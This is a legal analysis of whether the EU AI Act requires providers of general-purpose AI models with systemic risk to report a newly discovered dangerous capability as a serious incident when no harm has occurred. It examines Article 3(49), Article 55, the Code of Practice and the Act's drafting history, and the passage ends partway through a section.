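# Does the EU AI Act require a serious incident report when a general-purpose AI model is found to have a dangerous capability but no harm has occurred?

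## What do the rules say, and what is a newly found capability?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A smaller set concerns the models that these products run on. Under those rules, companies that offer the most capable models in the EU must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. A company may learn that its model is dangerous well before the model has harmed anyone. Whether it must then report anything depends on several definitions that refer to one another.

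### Which models, which companies, which authority

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The language models behind well-known chatbots are typical examples. The Act attaches extra duties to a small group of these models at or near the frontier of capability, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("models", for short).

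*Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's definitions, defines systemic risk in point 65. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to businesses and people further down the value chain. The impact can come from the models' reach or from their actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or on society at large. Because foreseeable effects are enough, a model can count as a model with systemic risk without having harmed anyone.

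According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps). A provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

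The provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A company outside Europe can also be a provider, such as an American firm that lets customers in the EU use its model over the internet. A business that adapts someone else's model usually is not a provider, because the Commission considers it one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

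The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Under the Act, any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so writers use the two names almost interchangeably.

### The reporting duty and the definition behind it

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- (a) to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
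- (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- (c) to keep track of, document and report serious incidents;
- (d) to protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The wording of duty (c) matters most here. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, the provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 sets no fixed number of days for reporting and does not define a serious incident.

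That explanation is in Article 3(49), which applies throughout the Act. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and it must be one that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or "serious harm" to someone's health;
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the way critical infrastructure (roughly, the facilities and networks that essential services depend on) is managed or operated;
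- (c) the infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) harm to property or the environment, if it is serious.

The condition that one of these harms has come about is the harm requirement.

Duties (a) and (b) concern risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm, so a provider can have a risk to assess before any harm has occurred. Duty (c) concerns incidents, which the Act defines separately, by their consequences. Most of the disagreement about discoveries that have caused no harm comes from this difference.

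The definition refers to an AI system, although Article 55 applies to companies that provide models. This is probably because the same definition also serves a separate reporting duty, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out in full. Under that duty, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and within two days where critical infrastructure is concerned.

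### Dates and fines

The duties of Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties, and the AI Office offered to work with providers informally.

That year is over, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. On 24 August the Office sent providers formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions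 about their duties under Article 55.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that has broken the rules "intentionally or negligently". A provider that fails to report because it was careless about what the law requires can therefore be fined, even if it hid nothing on purpose. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

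All this is current law: the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 3(49), 55 and 101 as they were.

### What the Code of Practice is, and what signing it does

Article 55 is short and doesn't explain what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it in a process that involved companies, researchers and civil society. Of its three chapters, the one on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter contains ten commitments, each with more specific "measures", and the ninth is about serious incidents. A provider that signs the Code also undertakes to give the AI Office a safety document on each model before release, called the Model Report, and to keep it up to date.

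Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties until a harmonised European standard replaces it. Providers that do not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes. Signing can also help a provider that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting it.

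The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to incidents. Meta is not on the list.

Signing the Code does not give a provider immunity. Following a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties the standard covers, but the Code has no such effect. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A voluntary document also cannot widen or narrow a definition in a law. The Code can be good evidence of how experts and the Commission understand a duty, and signatories have promised to follow it, but what counts as a serious incident under Article 55(1)(c) depends on the Act.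 Similarly, the Commission's guidelines indicate how it intends to enforce the Act, but the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation.

### A capability finding, and an example

A capability finding is the discovery, after a model's release, that the model can do something dangerous that earlier testing missed or underestimated. What the model has done, and what people have done with it, are separate facts.

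Such discoveries are to be expected. Tests before release can fail to reveal everything a model can do, which specialists call under-elicitation. Testers may give the model too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools, and so record a lower score than it could have reached. An ability can also appear later, for example when someone connects the model to better software or gives it more computing power for each task. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists both problems among the uncertainties for which signatories must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must also keep monitoring their models' capabilities after release and give independent evaluators access for that purpose, which is bound to uncover some new dangerous capabilities.

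The Code treats the discovery of a capability separately from incidents in at least one place. In Measure 1.3, Samwald and colleagues give examples of events that should make a signatory reassess its safety procedures. They list serious incidents and "near misses" (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not) under one item, and "materially changed capabilities" under the next. This is only a list of examples in a voluntary document, so it proves little about the Act. "Changed" is also an imperfect description of a newly found capability, because one that was always there but unmeasured has not, strictly speaking, changed.

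Suppose a provider releases a model in March, when both the duties and the enforcement powers apply. In June, the provider tests the model on a closed network with no connection to the outside world. The model finds flaws in widely used software that the software's makers don't know about, and turns them into working attacks. It does this far better than the pre-release tests had shown, but nobody has misused the model.

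The example is deliberately simple. The attacks hit nothing outside the test network, no criminal has acquired the capability, and no one has stolen the model. The legal position may change if any of these facts does. The danger is still more than theoretical, because the flaws are in software that people outside the laboratory rely on, and the provider's customers have had the same model since March.

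It is also the kind of danger the Act is meant to address. The European Commission, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names cyber offence among the risks of large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must deal with. So duties (a) and (b) clearly apply in June, and the provider has to evaluate the new ability, work out what risk it creates and reduce that risk. The open question is whether the provider must also report the finding to the AI Office as a serious incident under Article 55(1)(c), even though no harm has occurred.

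A provider that stays silent risks a fine if the reporting duty covers a newly found capability. If the duty does not cover it, a provider that reports has needlessly sent an authority a written description of unrepaired flaws under the heading "serious incident". The Act's confidentiality rules protect such information, and the Code's drafters recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but lawyers will still hesitate. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a guide for companies by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. It observes that this gives providers some leeway, though the regulator may later disagree with how they use it.

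For the AI Office, the question matters mainly because of timing. A report in June would reach it while there is still time to warn the software's makers or restrict access to the model. If Article 55(1)(c) requires no such report, the Office has to learn of the finding through disclosures that signatories have promised under the Code, from a whistleblower, or through its own requests for information, which work best when it already suspects something. It also can't simply fine a provider for keeping quiet, because it would first have to show that the Act required a report, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine if it disagrees.

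## What must have happened for a serious incident to exist?

An event is a serious incident only if it meets every part of Article 3(49). There must be an incident or malfunctioning, it must be "of an AI system", it must directly or indirectly lead to a harm, and the harm must be one that the article lists. The June test in the example meets some of these conditions and not others, and some are open to argument.

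### The Commission's draft guidance

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many words in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and that companies trying to set up reporting procedures have complained about the confusion. The fullest official attempt to explain them is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, written for the separate reporting duty that covers high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have come out since.

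The European Commission writes in the draft that it "is not dealing with" model providers' reporting duty under Article 55(1)(c), so they can't treat the draft as instructions addressed to them. It refers them to the Code of Practice, its separate guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and a reporting template for model providers. The Commission published that template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

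The draft is still useful because both reporting duties use the same definition. "Serious harm to a person's health" should therefore mean the same thing whether the cause was a hospital's diagnostic software or the model behind a chatbot, and the draft is good evidence of how the Commission understands such terms. It is weaker evidence where its reasoning depends on Article 73 itself or on the nature of high-risk products, which have a defined purpose that a general-purpose model lacks. The draft is also unfinished, and even the final version would not bind a court.

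### "An incident or malfunctioning"

The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission acknowledges this in the draft and looks at how other EU laws use the word, though it notes that their definitions do not apply to the AI Act. In the Medical Device Regulation, an incident includes any malfunction of a device or deterioration in its performance. In NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, it is an event that compromises data or network services. The Commission finds that such laws generally define incidents by their negative consequences, "actual or potential". It also gives its own description of an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance".

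If the consequences can be potential, the word "incident" does not by itself exclude an event that has harmed nobody, so any harm requirement must come from the rest of the definition.

The European Commission describes a malfunction as a function not performing as intended, or a system failing to uphold the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions. Its examples, which cover both, are undramatic: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

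It would be odd to say that the model in the June test malfunctioned, because the testers were checking whether it could find flaws and turn them into attacks, and it did so better than anyone had expected. It also didn't fail to "uphold" a stated performance, since failing to uphold something suggests falling short of it. The provider's documentation may well be wrong now, because the evaluation results it has to include understate what the model can do. But that is a defect in the documentation, which the provider can fix by updating it.

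The argument that the model malfunctioned is stronger if the provider had trained it to refuse requests for cyberattacks. If it wrote the attacks anyway, a safeguard did not perform as intended. But testers measuring a capability may switch such safeguards off first, in which case no safeguard has failed.

Even without a malfunction, the June test may have been an incident. The test run was an event, and the model behaved unexpectedly in it, which is one of the Commission's own examples. If downtime can be an incident, then a test in which a model breaks into software that nobody thought it could break into probably can be too. One objection is that an incident has to be something that happens, whereas an ability is a lasting property of a model. If the model could already do all this in March, only the provider's knowledge changed in June. Even so, counting the test as an incident seems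 the safer reading.

A threshold this low is workable only because the incident must also lead to one of the listed harms. Without that requirement, providers would flood the authorities with reports. A provider that wants to argue that it had nothing to report in June would therefore be unwise to rely on the word "incident".

### "Of an AI system"

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's website defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI model is more like a component, which is of no use until someone adds software to pass it questions and use the answers.

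The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that the Act defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems", although Article 55 binds providers of models. If a provider argued that models therefore cannot have serious incidents, a court would be very unlikely to agree. Article 55(1)(c) would then require nothing of providers, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision without any effect.

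There are two more sensible ways to reconcile the articles. One is to read "system" literally, as the AI system that contains the model. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes models as "typically integrated into" AI systems and adds that the rules for models still apply after integration. Article 55 leaves room for this reading. In the official text, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the duties on risk and on cybersecurity both mention the model, while the duty on incidents refers only to "serious incidents" without specifying whose. A provider would then have to report serious incidents of AI systems built on its model, including systems built by its customers. Few harmful events would fall outside this duty, since a model can hardly affect anyone except through a system, and even a criminal who downloads a model has to run it with other software.

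The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the other approach and replace "system" with "model" in the definition. Under this reading, a model's incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so in practice providers have to deal with it.

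The two approaches can give different answers when an AI system malfunctions but the model it uses does not. For example, a bank might build an assistant on another company's model, and a mistake in the bank's own software might cause serious harm. Read literally, the definition covers this, and the model's provider might have to report it. On the Commission's reading, the provider probably would not have to.

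Both approaches give the same result for the June test. The provider had connected its model to tools on a closed network, and the combination was very probably an AI system, since it worked with some autonomy and influenced a virtual environment. If the incident has to be one of the model itself, that condition is met because the model produced the attacks.

Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems. In its guidelines, the European Commission adapts the definition to models by changing "AI system" to "model" and keeping everything else, including the words "leads to" and all four harms. The guidelines therefore don't support the argument that the term has no fixed meaning for models and that the AI Office may include dangerous capabilities that have harmed nobody.

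The AI Office considers that the reporting duty also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These include exfiltration, in which someone, or the model itself, copies the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the provider's control. The European Commission's reason is that such breaches may have implications for the provider's duties on risk and cybersecurity.

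This addition is hard to reconcile with Article 3(49), because a thief can copy a model without causing any of the four harms, and the Court might not accept it. Even if it did, the addition requires a breach, and the June test involved none.

### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The incident has to cause the harm. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, it does so if, without the incident, the harm would not have occurred in the form it did, or probably would not have.

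"Indirectly" means that other events can come between the AI system and the harm. The European Commission gives three examples. An AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan. Recruitment software discards the CVs of highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining candidates. In each case, the harm occurs because a person or organisation acts on the system's output. That human decision does not by itself exempt the provider from reporting.

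The European Commission would count harm as a serious incident only if it results from the system's intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. This limit suits products with a defined purpose, such as diagnostic software. The boundary is much less clear for a general-purpose model, but the limit would rarely exempt a provider that knows its model is good at cyberattacks, because it is foreseeable that criminals would want to use such a model.

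Suppose that in July a criminal uses the model to write code that attacks a hospital's computers. The hospital has to postpone operations, and a patient dies because of the delay. Several decisions, including the criminal's, came between the model's output and the death, but the model could still have led to the death "indirectly". The provider might argue that the criminal would have managed just as well with another tool. That would be a serious argument about causation, and its strength would depend on the facts.

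Every one of these chains ends in harm to somebody. The word "indirectly" allows many steps between the cause and the harm, but the harm must still occur. In June, there is only a test result. A criminal might later discover the same ability, get past the safeguards, choose a target and succeed, but none of this has happened yet.

In the draft, the phrase "likely to be causal" refers to the link between the incident and the harm, so it does not cover harm that is itself only probable. Typically, a patient has died and the provider believes that its system was probably responsible. In the June example, the provider is certain about the model's ability but does not know whether there will ever be a victim.

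The Commission does make allowances for uncertainty about the facts. The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems has a field in which a provider can explain why an incident turned out not to be reportable. It also states that sending a report does not amount to a conclusion that the system caused or contributed to the alleged incident. If essential services have broken down and it is still unclear after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, the draft guidance recommends an initial report. By analogy, if the provider in June came across records suggesting that a customer had already used the model against a hospital, it would have good reason to send the AI Office a preliminary report without waiting for proof. In the example, it has no such records and no grounds to suspect that anyone has come to harm, so there is no suspected incident for a preliminary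 report to describe.

A neighbouring definition supports this reading. Point 61 of Article 3 defines a "widespread infringement" as an unlawful act or omission that has harmed, or "is likely to harm", the collective interests of individuals in several member states. The final text of point 49 contains no such phrase. Providers of high-risk systems must report a widespread infringement within two days, but the European Commission takes the view that this deadline applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident. The reference to likely harm in point 61 therefore does not widen point 49.

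### The four harms

Limb (a) of the definition covers death and serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission borrows its criteria for serious harm from guidance on medical devices. They include life-threatening illness or injury, even temporary impairment of a bodily function, a hospital stay, and chronic or serious psychological illness. Medical treatment given to prevent a life-threatening illness or an impairment also counts, so a patient treated just in time has suffered serious harm in this sense. Of all the criteria in the draft, this one comes closest to covering an averted disaster, but it still requires an actual patient, and nobody needed treatment because of the June test.

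Limb (b) is much harder to satisfy than it first appears. The disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. The European Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it might lead to an imminent threat to life, if it destroys key infrastructure, or if it disrupts social and economic activities. For irreversibility it suggests looking at whether:

- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
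- the disruption has contaminated water, soil or air;
- essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, have gone and nobody can reliably reconstruct them;
- a critical point in a network, such as a power substation, is permanently out of action and would take years to replace;
- a satellite is lost that would take years to replace.

Many real cyberattacks would not meet this threshold. If an attack written by the model blacked out a city for two days, and engineers then restored the power with all the equipment intact, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The provider would have to report it only if the blackout had also caused one of the other harms, such as a death.

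The draft also compares limb (b) with the NIS 2 directive, which requires operators of important services to notify the authorities of an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. The European Commission counts such an incident as a serious incident under the AI Act only if it has actually caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. This excludes incidents that are only capable of causing disruption, even though NIS 2 covers them.

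Limb (c) differs from the others because the result it requires is a breach of law, namely the infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". Recruitment software that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity can meet this limb without injuring anyone or breaking anything. An incident can therefore be serious under the Act even if, in everyday language, no damage has been done.

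Limb (c) is the only one that does not contain the word "serious", but the European Commission would still require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter of Fundamental Rights is the EU's bill of rights). Its examples are recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

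The Commission justifies this by arguing that the duty to report covers only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The practical concern is reasonable, but the argument from the word "serious" is close to circular, because Article 3(49) defines which incidents are serious. A court could well decide that lawmakers left "serious" out of limb (c) on purpose.

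On either view, limb (c) requires that somebody has infringed an obligation. In June the model attacked copies of software on a closed network. It discriminated against nobody, and the test did not involve anyone's personal data. If the provider had filled the test network with real customer records that it had no right to use, there might have been an infringement, but the cause would have been the provider's handling of the data, not the newly found ability. One could also argue that the provider's inadequate testing before release was the infringement, but that reading is far removed from the Commission's examples.

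Limb (d), serious harm to property or the environment, looks the most relevant to cyberattacks, but the draft guidance was plainly written with physical objects in mind. The European Commission regards property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, though it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Other factors are the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, knock-on effects, and whether the owner can restore the property to its former state. If an attack wiped a company's data, it would not be obvious how to apply a percentage of the purchase price to a database built up over twenty years, or to software that its makers give away.

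They matter less in June. The attacks may have crashed machines on the test network, and the definition does not state that the damaged property must belong to someone else, but this harm is not serious because the provider can reset a test machine in minutes. The software's makers will have to spend money on repairs once they learn of the flaws. But the flaws were in their products before the model found them, so it is hard to describe that expense as damage the model did to their property.

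For environmental harm, the European Commission refers to EU laws on environmental liability and environmental crime, and to factors such as how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. An attack on a chemical plant could qualify, but a test on an isolated network does not.

### The result for the June test

On the plain wording, the discovery in June is not a serious incident. The test can probably count as an incident, and the provider would gain little by disputing that it involved an AI system or model in the relevant sense. But it has not led to a death, an injury, an irreversible disruption, an infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. The technology news site TNW similarly observes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model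 behaves in ways nobody intended but without concrete consequences.

This is true however serious the danger is. If a model could disable half the hospitals in Europe, its provider would have to do more to assess and reduce that risk, but would not have to report a serious incident under Article 55(1)(c), because none of the harms in Article 3(49) would have occurred.

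## Did the lawmakers choose to leave out events that only might cause harm?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined serious incidents to include events that "might have led or might lead" to harm, as well as those that did. The final text lacks those words. If the lawmakers deliberately removed them, a provider has a good argument that a finding like the one in June, which has harmed nobody, falls outside Article 3(49).

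### The wording at each stage

The Commission proposes EU laws, and two bodies must then agree on them: the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states. Each settles its own position first, and their negotiators then work out a common text. A negotiating paper of 24 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), prints the competing versions of the definition next to each other. (The Council used this title for all the papers discussed here, so their dates are the easiest way to tell them apart.) The definition was then point 44 of Article 3, and its opening words changed as follows:

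| Text | The event | Its link to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | "any incident" | "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" |
| Council's position, December 2022 | "any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | "any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" |
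| Negotiators' draft agreement, November 2023 | "any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | "directly or indirectly leads to" |
| Final Act, 2024 | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | "directly or indirectly leads to" |

The Council dropped the words covering events that only might cause harm at some point between April 2021 and December 2022. In November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the Council's work, circulated a partial rewrite that added malfunctions and breaches of fundamental-rights law to the definition of a serious incident (Council of the European Union, 2021). By the time ministers unanimously adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, the definition covered only an event that "leads to" harm, as the Council's November 2022 text shows (Council of the European Union, 2022).

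Neither paper gives a reason. In 2021 the Slovenian chair wrote only that a number of definitions had been "fine-tuned", and the ten-page introduction to the 2022 text does not mention serious incidents.

In Amendment 199 of its June 2023 position, the European Parliament added malfunctions to the same sentence but kept the wider wording, "might have led or might lead". The draft agreement of November 2023 nevertheless follows the Council's position and cites it as the source of the text. The negotiators had marked this line green, meaning it was ready for confirmation, whereas they marked unresolved political questions red. The definition of a serious incident was not among the twelve topics they left for the final round of talks.

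Later changes to the definition were small and did not restore the words about possible harm. "Damage" became "harm", "breach" became "infringement", and the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure became its "management or operation".

### When the duty for models arrived

For most of this time the draft Act contained no incident-reporting duty for general-purpose AI. Under the Slovenian text of 2021, offering a general-purpose AI system would not have triggered any of the Act's requirements. The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk rules to such systems, including Article 61, on monitoring products after their release, but not Article 62, on reporting serious incidents. The paper containing this text is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

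Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others build on. Negotiations over the rules moved slowly, and on 17 October 2023 the Council of the European Union could offer its members only possible "landing zones" for a compromise, "without concrete drafting proposals".

In a paper of 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union set out a draft "Article D" for models with systemic risk. Its paragraph 1(c) is almost identical to today's Article 55(1)(c). The main difference is that providers would have reported to the Commission instead of the AI Office. The reporting duty therefore seems to have entered the text in the last weeks before the final round of talks, which began on 6 December.

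There is little sign that anyone asked how the existing definition would fit models. The member states' ambassadors received the definition in the paper of 24 November and the new duty in a separate paper four days later. The second paper came with several new definitions for the model rules, but none for incidents. Its covering note describes the proposed duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity but does not mention incident reporting. The note's questions for the ambassadors are about energy consumption and exemptions for open-source models. The ambassadors also had a larger dispute to settle. Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that week that France, Germany and Italy did not support the proposed approach to foundation models.

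The final Act has one sentence on the subject, in recital 115, which says a provider should report if, despite its efforts to prevent risks, "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This sentence is specifically about models, yet it still describes an incident as something that happens when prevention has failed. The recital doesn't address a danger that the provider finds before it causes an incident.

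### Two texts that cover possible harm

The words that the Council deleted very probably came from the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. That regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health, and the Commission's 2021 wording is very similar.

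Suppose an infusion pump starts to deliver ten times the prescribed dose, and a nurse switches it off before the patient is hurt. Under the formula, the manufacturer has to report the fault because it might have led to a death. The regulation also defines "incident" broadly, to include inadequate information from the manufacturer. A company that discovers that its instructions understate a danger may therefore have to report this before any patient is harmed. The provider in June is in a fairly similar position, because its documents understate what its model can do.

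In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose work includes developing common terms for AI policy, instead used "incident" for events that have caused harm and "hazard" for events that could. It defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident" or a disaster.

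The June finding fits this definition well. A "circumstance" can be a lasting state of affairs, so the finding fits whether the ability appeared in June or had been there since March. The provider knows that the model can produce working attacks on widely used software, and it is plausible that someone will use it to do so.

The OECD's definitions show that specialists who wanted to include possible harm thought it needed a separate term from "incident". The definitions aren't evidence of what the EU's lawmakers intended, though, because the OECD published them after Parliament had voted on the Act and had partly based its definition of an incident on the EU's draft.

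### The argument from omission

Lawyers often argue that a court should not read a wider wording into a law if the legislature knew of that wording and didn't use it. The argument is weak if the legislature was silent, since it may never have thought of the point. It is stronger here because the proposal included the wider wording, the Council removed it, Parliament asked to keep it, and both then adopted a text without it.

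The history also suggests that "indirectly" has always referred to the number of steps between an event and actual harm, so a dangerous ability does not "indirectly lead to" harm simply by making it more likely. In the 2021 proposal, "directly or indirectly leads" stood next to "might have led or might lead". The second phrase would have added nothing if "indirectly" had already covered possible harm.

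When the lawmakers wanted to cover possible harm, they said so, both elsewhere in the Act and in another law. Parliament's June 2023 amendments introduced the phrase "is likely to harm" in the definition of a widespread infringement, and the final Act kept it. In December 2022, eight days after the Council settled its position on the AI Act, Parliament and the Council signed a directive on critical infrastructure that requires operators to report incidents that have "the potential to significantly disrupt" essential services.

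The 2021 wording might not have covered the June test, because the provider could have argued that a lasting ability is not an "incident". A regulator would have answered that the test was an incident and that what it revealed "might lead" to serious harm, and would probably have had the better argument. Under the present wording, the regulator would need to show actual harm, and none has occurred.

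### How much weight would a court give to this history?

The Court of Justice interprets a provision mainly by its wording, context and aim. Drafting history can support the result but seldom decides a case. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a case about who may challenge EU laws in court, the Court accepted that a provision's origins can help to interpret it, and relied on papers in which the drafters had explained their choice of words. The Council's papers on the AI Act contain no such explanation, so the Court would have to guess why the words were removed.

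In *Antonissen* (1991), the Court refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because nothing in the wording of the law reflected it. That judgment limits the use of drafting history, but it is less of a problem for the argument from omission. The provider would be asking the Court to apply the words "leads to" as they stand, and would use the history only to confirm their ordinary meaning.

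The Council marked its negotiating papers "LIMITE", which restricts their circulation, and a court may hesitate to rely heavily on documents that the public could not freely read at the time. But the Commission's proposal and Parliament's amendments were public, so anyone can compare them with the final Act and see that the wider wording is missing.

The drafting history would matter most if the Court found the text ambiguous. If the Court considered "leads to" clear, it could reach the same result without looking at the drafts.

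### Does a choice about high-risk systems apply to models?

A more serious objection is that the Council narrowed the definition with different products in mind. At the time, only providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and medical diagnostics, would have had to report serious incidents. The Council may have feared that thousands of companies would report near misses. That would be a sensible reason to narrow the definition for high-risk systems, but a poor one for frontier models, which only a few companies provide. The Council did not record its reason, so this is a plausible guess.

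Under Article 20(2) of the Act, a provider that becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a similar duty, so authorities could still learn about a dangerous high-risk system before it hurt someone, even after "might lead" was removed from the definition of a serious incident. In November 2023, the negotiators reused the term "serious incident" for general-purpose AI models and kept the narrow definition, but Article 55 contains no equivalent duty for those models.

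This makes it unlikely that the lawmakers deliberately decided that the AI Office should not be told about dangerous capabilities. It is much less clear that a court could read the Act to require such reports. Article 3 applies its definitions to the whole Act, and a court would need a strong reason to give "serious incident" one meaning in Article 73 and another in Article 55. The negotiators also addressed possible harm from models in the same paper as the new reporting duty, where they defined systemic risk by a model's "potential to cause serious negative impact". They required providers to assess and mitigate those risks, and to report serious incidents. Article 20(2) can also be used against the wider reading, because there the lawmakers wrote an explicit duty to notify a risk.

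The best evidence that the lawmakers did not mean to leave out these events is the purpose of incident reporting. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems lists as the first aim an "early warning system" that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns or important risks". A report in June would serve that aim better than a report after the first attack on a hospital. But a reporting duty that begins with the first serious harm can also provide early warning, because it may help authorities prevent a second. The lawmakers adopted the Act without the deleted words, which would have given authorities an earlier warning.

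## Can a wider reading bring a harmless finding within the duty?

No court has yet ruled on what "serious incident" means for a general-purpose AI model, so a lawyer could still argue that Article 55(1)(c) covers the June finding despite its plain wording. Few people have made such arguments in print. Sysart's *Serious incident reporting*, a consultancy's web guide with little legal weight, makes one about high-risk systems. It says a diagnostic system that consistently misses certain signs of illness could be a serious incident "even if no individual patient has yet been harmed", because harm is foreseeable. Academic writing tends to assume the narrower reading. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), for instance, introduces incident reporting as the stage that comes "once a harm has occurred".

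Most of the arguments for a wider duty are therefore only arguments that a regulator might one day make to the Court of Justice.

### How the Court of Justice interprets a law

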